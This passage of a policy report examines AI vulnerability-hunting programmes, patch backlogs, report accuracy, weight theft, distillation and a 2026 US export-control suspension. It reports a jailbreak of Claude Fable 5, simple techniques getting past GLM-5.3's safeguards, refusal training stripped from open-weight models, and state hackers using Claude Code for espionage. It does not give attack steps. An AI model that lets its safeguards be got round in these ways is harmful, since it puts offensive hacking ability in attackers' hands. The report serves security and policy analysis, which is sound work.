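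Punto Informatico also reports more than 9,300 patches. Dividing this by the 129,000 flaws (about 7%) doesn't give a repair rate, because the two counts cover different sets of partners. The flaw count includes every partner in the survey, but fewer than half disclosed how many flaws they had patched, as Todd explains in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

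The share of flaws fixed by the partners that reported patches depends on how many flaws those partners had found. They would have fixed about 16% if they had found 60,000, but about 62% if they had found 15,000. It is also unclear whether the 9,300 fixes include any for flaws found by Anthropic's own scans. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the number of flaws found and the number fixed for the same group of partners.

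Results from individual companies are easier to interpret. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla, while testing Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Customers of the scanning tool Claude Security used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks.

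These companies were mostly repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer that a flaw mattered, and they could assign paid staff to fix it. Anthropic gives the same explanation for why Claude Security's customers patched faster than open-source projects. A company that runs its software on its own servers can also install the repair for all its customers at once.

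Defenders who repair everything one model finds also have to start again when a better model arrives. Months after Mozilla's fixes, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox. Some may have been in newer code, but earlier AI testing had evidently missed others.

OpenAI has published less about repairs. Its figure of 948 Linux kernel flaws is the number it could exploit with GPT-6 Cyber, and doesn't show how many have been patched. In August it had also reported over 400 flaws in an unnamed operating system kernel, and was still working with its partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix them.

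### The open-source backlog

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's results more closely for open-source software because the company keeps a public dashboard. Anthropic had reported flaws in 281 projects by 22 May, according to dashboard figures copied in a post on a software security mailing list (Openwall, 2026), and in 680 by the dashboard's 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
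|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. But Anthropic counted more than six new reports for every new patch, so the number of unpatched reported flaws nearly tripled.

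Much of the delay occurs before maintainers learn about a flaw. Anthropic passes candidate flaws to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009, yet maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't reported many real flaws because it and the firms lack the capacity.

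This backlog is dangerous because a model has already found these flaws, so attackers with a similar model could find them too. The people who could repair them don't yet know they exist. The list of flaws would also be valuable to a thief.

Anthropic has tried to speed up repairs by sending some findings to maintainers without outside review. On 8 October it introduced OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The dashboard's November total for direct reports was lower, at 3,225. Anthropic attributes the fall in its totals to duplicates and withdrawn findings, so some maintainers may have read about the same flaw twice.

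In May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number:

- Most reports were still within the 90-day period.
- Some projects had probably fixed flaws without announcing it.
- Maintainers were already overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the reports Anthropic had made by 22 May, which had all passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some reports didn't need a patch, because the 1,129 unvetted findings Anthropic had sent by May must have included false alarms, and it later discovered many duplicates.

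Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates how long repairs take, because it can include only fixed flaws, and 455 of the 530 had no patch at the time. Maintainers tend to finish the easy repairs first, so the average rises as they complete the harder ones.

### How good the reports are

Incorrect reports waste maintainers' time. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings in open-source software as high or critical. Independent firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to the full set and estimated that nearly 3,900 would turn out to be serious. This assumes that the findings not yet assessed are similar to the assessed ones.

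Maintainers have been more sceptical than the firms. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the severity ratings of flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. A team that relied on Claude's ratings would have no good way of telling which flaws to fix first, because nearly all of them would be rated high or critical.

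The worst results come from curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still undecided.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites the curl results as a reason to doubt Anthropic's latest accuracy figure of 94.2%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that figure covers only findings that an outside firm had reviewed, whereas VulnCheck links curl's reports to OSS Scanner, which leaves the checking to the maintainer. Curl is also a single project that people have already searched very thoroughly for flaws.

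But the 94.2% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. A security firm can count such a finding as correct even if it is of no use to the maintainer. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

### What the sceptics' counts show

VulnCheck argues mainly that few public results support the claims Anthropic made at the launch. By November it had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year. It also counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in September, and compared them with the 37,966 candidates.

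That comparison exaggerates the failure, because most of the candidates had never had an outside review and maintainers couldn't fix flaws that nobody had reported to them. Anthropic's dashboard also counts many more patches than the ledger. Its total rose by 208, from 421 in September to 629 in November, where VulnCheck found 15. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic doesn't reveal a flaw's details until its disclosure period has closed. Garrity raised the mismatch in September, and Anthropic should explain it. Even by Anthropic's higher count, seven out of eight reported flaws have no known patch.

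CVE records are also an incomplete measure. They appear late, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without requesting one, and a company that repairs a flaw in its internal systems usually has no reason to publish anything. The partners' total of 129,000 flaws could therefore be accurate even though there are only 442 records, but outsiders can't verify most of it.

Attackers appear to have used few of the published flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on two of the 442, one in Ghost, a program for running websites, and one in Rejetto HTTP File Server. Its wider study of the first half of 2026 found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. Todd describes this as about the same as the rate for vulnerabilities in general.

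VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence against the more alarming claims about Mythos. The number could also be low because defenders are repairing flaws in time, or because attackers are using some of them undetected. Aviv Nahum, co-founder of the security company Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws for what they can gain from them. This is plausible because even a serious flaw is of little use to a criminal if nothing valuable runs on the affected software.

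The published flaws are also a poor guide to those still unpatched. Anthropic keeps unpatched flaws secret for as long as its deadlines allow, so attackers have to find them independently. A low rate of attacks while few people have a strong model doesn't show how common attacks would be if many people had one. In 18 cases, Anthropic reported a flaw that the project had already patched because other defenders had found it first. Those duplicate discoveries were harmless, but VulnCheck warns that criminals could also find some of the unpatched flaws independently and exploit them.

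### Patches as a guide for attackers

A patch protects users who install it but puts the rest at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and work out the flaw. In open-source software, the change is public. For example, the repair to CVE-2026-15903 had to restore a missing check in V8's compiler, so a skilled reader who found the change would know roughly what kind of web program could exploit the flaw.

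Turning a known flaw into a working attack used to take an expert a lot of time. AI models have become much better at it, as the ExploitGym results show. Anthropic warned in May that this improvement makes the period before users install a patch more dangerous.

The effect on users depends on how quickly they install patches. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a patch every 30 days. If attackers have a working exploit t days after the patch comes out, the share of machines still vulnerable is

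0.5^(t/30)

If attackers took 63 days to write an exploit, 23% of machines would still be unprotected when it was ready. The share would be 85% if they took seven days and 98% if they took one. To keep it at 23% against the seven-day exploit, users would have to install patches nine times as fast.

There is little good data on how quickly defenders repair flaws or how quickly attackers use them. John Vecchi, marketing chief at the security company Mitiga, said in July that the mean time to exploit had fallen from about 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, meaning that the average attack now begins a week before the fix. Cybercrime Magazine's *Digging Into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* (2026) quotes him without giving the data behind the claim, and Mitiga sells protection against such attacks.

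A mean of this kind can also be misleading. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. Determining how often attackers learn from patches would therefore require the full distribution of times, separated into attacks that began before and after each patch.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's. If that period starts when the fix becomes available, many users would still be vulnerable when Anthropic released the full technical details after its 45-day wait. Anthropic can extend the wait if the fix is unusually complicated to install or the software is very widely used.

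Delays are longest for software inside other products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An attacker could have used it to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer still has to put the new version into an update, which owners then have to install. Anthropic's dashboard would already count such a flaw as patched.

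Keeping a fix secret would only leave everyone exposed to whoever finds the flaw next, so defenders need to shorten the delays. AI can help write the patches. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, and Anthropic's policy is to send maintainers a suggested fix with a report where it can. In the scans Anthropic announced in August, a person has to approve every patch before anyone applies it, TNW (2026) reported. This review slows patching, but a hasty patch can break a program or introduce a new flaw.

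Users can also protect themselves in ways that don't depend on any one patch. Anthropic recommends multi-factor authentication, safer default settings on networks, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, told Todd that finding flaws faster must be combined with defences built into a system's design. These measures can contain an attack on a flaw that defenders haven't found yet.

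The best time to catch a flaw is before the software is released, when no vulnerable machines need updating and attackers have no public patch to study. Some Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to check new code before release. These checks will do little for the programs already running in hospitals and water plants, whose owners still have to wait for a patch and then install it.

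## What changes when states are the attackers or the gatekeepers?

Vetted access gives defenders a head start, and states are the attackers best placed to end it. Checks on applicants do little to stop them, because most of the ways a state can get a strong hacking model don't involve applying for an account. Governments also have power over everyone else's access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

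### How a state can get the capability

A government that wants a model like Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber can train one, steal one, copy one by training another model on its answers, get access to one through an approved user, or download the best open-weight model instead.

| Route | What the state needs | Does checking users raise the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | Chips, data, money and skilled researchers | No, because the state never opens an account |
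| Stealing the weights | A way into the developer's systems, or a recruit on its staff | No, only the developer's own security does |
| Copying a model through its outputs | Millions of answers, usually collected through many accounts | Somewhat, if every account needs a real person's identity |
| Front company or insider | A plausible business, or an employee of a real one | Somewhat, through document checks, background checks and seat limits |
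| Open-weight model | A download and computers to run it | No |

Training costs wouldn't deter a rich state. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Chips and know-how are harder to get, but know-how tends to leak. RAND explained in a later report that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain than a file of weights. A state can hire a researcher who remembers how a lab trained its model. Of the two policies, only a compute cap could affect this route, and only if the state obeyed the cap or couldn't get enough chips to exceed it.

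### Stealing the weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it outside its vetted access program, with no classifier or monitoring. They could also retrain it to refuse less, as OpenAI does for its approved customers. The weights contain the result of all the computation, data and research that went into training. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used, but RAND notes that it might be possible to infer this from the weights. After that, the main expense would be running the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

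The usual scale for protection against theft comes from the same RAND report and has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
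| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 matters because a model that can find zero-days in most software would be a top-priority target. A developer might withstand years of routine probing and still lose the model's weights to an intelligence service that assigned its best people to the job.

RAND based the scale on attack methods, of which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38, and on experts' estimates of which attackers could carry out each one. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The levels are therefore informed judgments about what should work, and a developer that meets the requirements for SL4 hasn't necessarily shown that it can keep out a state.

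The size of frontier models helps defenders. To take made-up numbers, suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to 10 megabits per second. Copying the weights over the network would take

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) / (10^7 bits per second) = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds

or about 18 and a half days, which gives the security team time to notice. But the limit would do nothing about someone who walks out with a disk. The developer also can't keep the weights on isolated machines, because customers expect the model to answer at any hour. Anthropic offers the models in its Cyber Verification Program through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own platform, which probably adds to the number of systems it has to defend.

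RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited reports about models from Meta and Mistral, a French developer.

The labs' public statements in 2026 give outsiders little basis for judging whether the labs could stop a state from stealing model weights. OpenAI encrypts GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key, but it lists its security controls without stating which of RAND's categories of attacker they would stop. Anthropic's June commitments to the US government mostly concerned testing models, reporting misuse and joint research. The closest to a promise about theft was a commitment to work towards a shared, voluntary "security and evaluation standard". More convincing evidence would be a trial in which a team with a state's skills, money and patience tried to steal the weights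 and an outside body reported the result.

### Copying a model through its answers

A state or a company can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of using it to copy Claude. It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

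Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might also produce, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. Others sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability. The copiers often bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data, and saw it redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

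Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, in some cases by matching technical records to individual staff. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, which it argued for again in the same announcement. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. This gives Anthropic's account some support, though OpenAI has the same commercial interest.

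The number of accounts is easier to establish than the effect of the copying. Anthropic claims that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it hasn't measured how good their models would have been without the copying. It also warns that such labs can pass these abilities to military and intelligence services, though it didn't document a case.

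Identity checks would make copying on this scale harder. If each verified identity cost $100 (an invented price), 24,000 accounts would cost $2.4 million, which a government could easily afford. Finding 24,000 people willing to show a passport and take a live selfie would be a bigger obstacle. But these checks apply to the security programs, which a copier may not need. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and at reasoning through long tasks. The Chinese labs were collecting those skills from ordinary accounts and did not need to ask about hacking.

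Distillation also weakens the separation between Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale in June, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for approved defenders. The two share an underlying model, so a copy trained on Fable's harmless programming answers may acquire some of the skill that makes Mythos dangerous. Whoever made the copy can then add security training.

### Front companies and insiders

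A state that wants a model's help with a particular operation can open an account. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described another campaign, this one Russian-aligned, against more than 20 organisations. CyberScoop also said that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers used to have over lone criminals.

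These users had Claude's ordinary models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was one of illicit copying. Restricted access may therefore have kept the strongest models away from state hackers. But Mythos had been available outside Anthropic only since April, and the company selected notable cases from the operations it had caught. A state agency that got hold of Mythos would presumably be harder to catch than the groups in the report.

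A state could easily set up a front company that meets Anthropic's requirements. Its intelligence service could even have the company earn a CVE credit by reporting a flaw the service already knows about. Vetting would take the service some time and staff, but little for an agency that sets up such companies anyway.

A state agency can also gain access by recruiting or threatening someone who already works for an approved organisation. A background check can't detect pressure that starts later, but limiting how many employees have access leaves fewer worth recruiting.

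Governments can help with this problem because an intelligence service may know that a respectable-looking firm works for a rival state, which a business registry would not reveal. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Its instructions describe no such review for Red Team Access, which already permits exploit development. A foreign intelligence service would therefore do better to apply for Red Team Access and avoid the US government's scrutiny.

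### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government used its power over access most forcefully on 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

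| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | A presidential executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
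| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The order covered anyone who wasn't an American citizen or lawful resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even the later Cyber Verification Program wouldn't solve that, because Anthropic doesn't verify every user in an approved organisation.

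Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, which Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. Tech Policy Press reported that officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

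The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when given the same task, and that all eight models the company tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

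The result for Kimi K2.7 matters most because the model's developer, Moonshot, is one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude. If a Chinese model could already do what the report described, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep that ability from China. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this outcome. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

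The government had a better argument than the Amazon report. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would give anyone with an account most of what Anthropic reserved for its partners. No tester had found one, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. An official concerned about this might reasonably have wanted better safeguards before hundreds of millions of people had access. That would have been a reason to delay the 9 June release, and officials had a chance to raise it in the weeks before, when Anthropic worked with the government on testing the safeguards.

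The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Only Glasswing partners had access to it, and they were using it to find and fix flaws. When the department relaxed the order after two weeks, American organisations regained access first. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, citing Semafor, reported that there were more than 100 of them, including large companies and government agencies. On 30 June, with the controls already lifted, Anthropic was still working out with the government when its other partners, including the foreign ones, would get Mythos 5 back.

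### The terms of restoration

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the requirement and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

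Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments the same day. It will give government testers access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before broad release. It will also notify officials of serious jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. It has set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

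Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says government testers agreed that its safeguards, old and new, were extremely strong. The drawback is that Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement interrupts the work of programmers all over the world.

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

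- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, because cheaper models could do the same work. A company could use a scale like this to decide what to fix first, and officials could use it to justify acting or not acting in a way that others can check. But the scale would apply to the same companies that are drafting it, so a government would be unwise to adopt their scores without testing them.

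In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government had requested this limit but not ordered it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

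### Is using a model an export?

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreign person. When someone abroad typed a question to Fable 5, the model's weights neither left the country nor reached a foreign person. The government's case therefore depended on treating access to the model as an export, and lawyers doubted that the government could do so.

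Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies the opposite in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under those opinions, using software in the cloud isn't an export if the provider doesn't hand over the technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department wouldn't need the bill if it already had that power.

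Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a release has to reveal the technology, and Fable's users see only its answers. The department could reply that enough answers reveal the model, because a competitor can distil them. The essay counters that engineers can, with much work, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on releases to foreigners don't cover that version.

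The order's scope was another weak point. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries, but applied it to foreigners everywhere, including Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but found no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on such grounds.

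In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice procedures in the law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global reported. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the order a week later.

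If using a model counts as an export, which is disputed, the US government can decide who belongs to any vetted access program run from the United States, and can do so through a private letter to the company. The executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but that didn't help Anthropic on 12 June.

### Allied governments as customers

Foreign governments now depend on these programs for their defence. OpenAI supplies its security models to NATO's communications agency, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. It also supplies them to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency; national agencies in France, Germany and Poland; and Ukraine's digital ministry, which uses the models to protect civilian infrastructure from persistent attacks.

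Among these agencies, ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and all four now have published fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for those institutions, also used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of those. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI picked these examples for its own publicity, but the fixes are public.

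An order like the one in June would cut off all of these agencies, since all their staff are foreign under its terms. Ukraine would lose a defensive tool during a war because of a dispute it had no part in. A country outside the alliance has even less assurance of access. It has to ask an American company, and the American government may have a say in the decision, even though that country's hospitals and power stations run the same software as everyone else's.

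Allied agencies may also want to attack. OpenAI describes its work with governments as authorised defence, but in 2026 it supported Crossed Swords, an exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. Participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and work alongside AI agents for "cyber operations", a term that in military usage includes attacks on an opponent's systems. The exercise was training, and doesn't show that any government has used OpenAI's models against a real target.

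For a company, an "authorised" test is one that the system's owner has agreed to, but a government can authorise its own hackers under its own law to enter a foreign network without asking the owner. Anthropic requires someone with authority over the systems to approve each test. On a plain reading, this rule excludes espionage, but secrecy laws may prevent an agency from showing evidence that it complies.

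Governments can also misuse defensive results. An agency that finds a zero-day in a common router can report it, as the Polish team did, or keep it for a future operation and leave every other user exposed, including those in its own country. Countries without access have good reason to worry about this, and nothing in the companies' published entry requirements would reassure them. Requiring government members to report what they find by a deadline, with an outside auditor, would help, although intelligence services would probably resist.

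### National control or an independent body

The case for leaving these decisions to national governments rests on powers that only they have. They have intelligence about front companies and can punish people who lie on an application. They can also help a developer defend its weights against another state's best hackers, which may be beyond any company on its own. In a democracy, governments are accountable to voters and courts, while the staff who review applications at Anthropic or OpenAI are unelected. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and a government pursuing that aim would want to know who was using the best models.

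The events of June count against this case, at least as the US government handled them. Officials acted on a weak example, gave no detailed reasons and imposed a measure meant for hostile countries that also affected friendly ones. They then chose which organisations would get the model back first. A government with that much discretion can also reward companies it likes or pressure an ally during a trade dispute.

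The independent body that Anthropic suggested in the same announcement would bring together companies and governments. It could publish one set of criteria for all the labs and hear appeals from people they turn away. It would have no product to sell, so a security firm wouldn't need approval from a competitor. A hospital network in Brazil or Indonesia could apply to a body in which its own government had a say.

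But an independent body would have trouble getting the information it needed. Intelligence services rarely share what they know about front companies, and they would share even less with an organisation that included their rivals. China and Russia could demand access for their own agencies if they were members, but without them much of the world would see the body as an American project. It also couldn't have stopped the order of 12 June, because Anthropic is an American company and must obey American law wherever its admissions decisions are made.

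Splitting the work between an independent body and governments seems more realistic than choosing one of them. The independent body could set the criteria, handle appeals and audit what government members do with the flaws they find. Governments would warn it about particular applicants and keep an emergency power to stop a release. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The statute would need to require stated reasons, set an expiry date and let a judge see the secret evidence. It should also let officials exempt defenders from the first day, since the trusted partners waited two weeks in June.

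Other countries would still depend on American law and on whoever was applying it, so their governments have a reason to pay for their own models or build their defences around open-weight ones. Foreign officials cannot switch off open-weight models, but developers also cannot check who uses them.

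## What protection remains once open-weight models catch up?

Vetted access keeps a hacking capability from attackers only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. On one test of exploit writing, this happened about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders keep the fixes they made in that time, and the newest closed models are still ahead, but nobody can recall the open model or control who uses it.

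### Why the controls stop working

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can check the account, run a classifier and keep a record of each request. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine, so the developer has no account to vet or ban and never sees the prompts. The developer loses these controls permanently, because people can go on copying the weights after it takes them down, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

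An open-weight model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so they come with the download. But AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily by changing them. Anyone with the skill to do so can then share the altered model with people without that skill.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August, had weak safeguards even before anyone altered it. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still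 did most of its normal work. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from results like these. But AISI, which had no such interest, also met little resistance from other open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after AISI's staff tried again a few times.

Hardware still limits some users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, so many people will pay a hosting company to run the model. The host can keep logs and close accounts, much as Anthropic does, but a criminal can move to a host that asks fewer questions or rent servers and run the model on them. This limit also weakens over time. The research institute Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics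 chips matched the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### How AISI measured the gap

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It chose them because each may have been the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. For each, AISI looked for closed models with about the same score and counted the months between the release dates.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

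- 18 for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in security
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

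For the second part, AISI used ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker who already has a way in must complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

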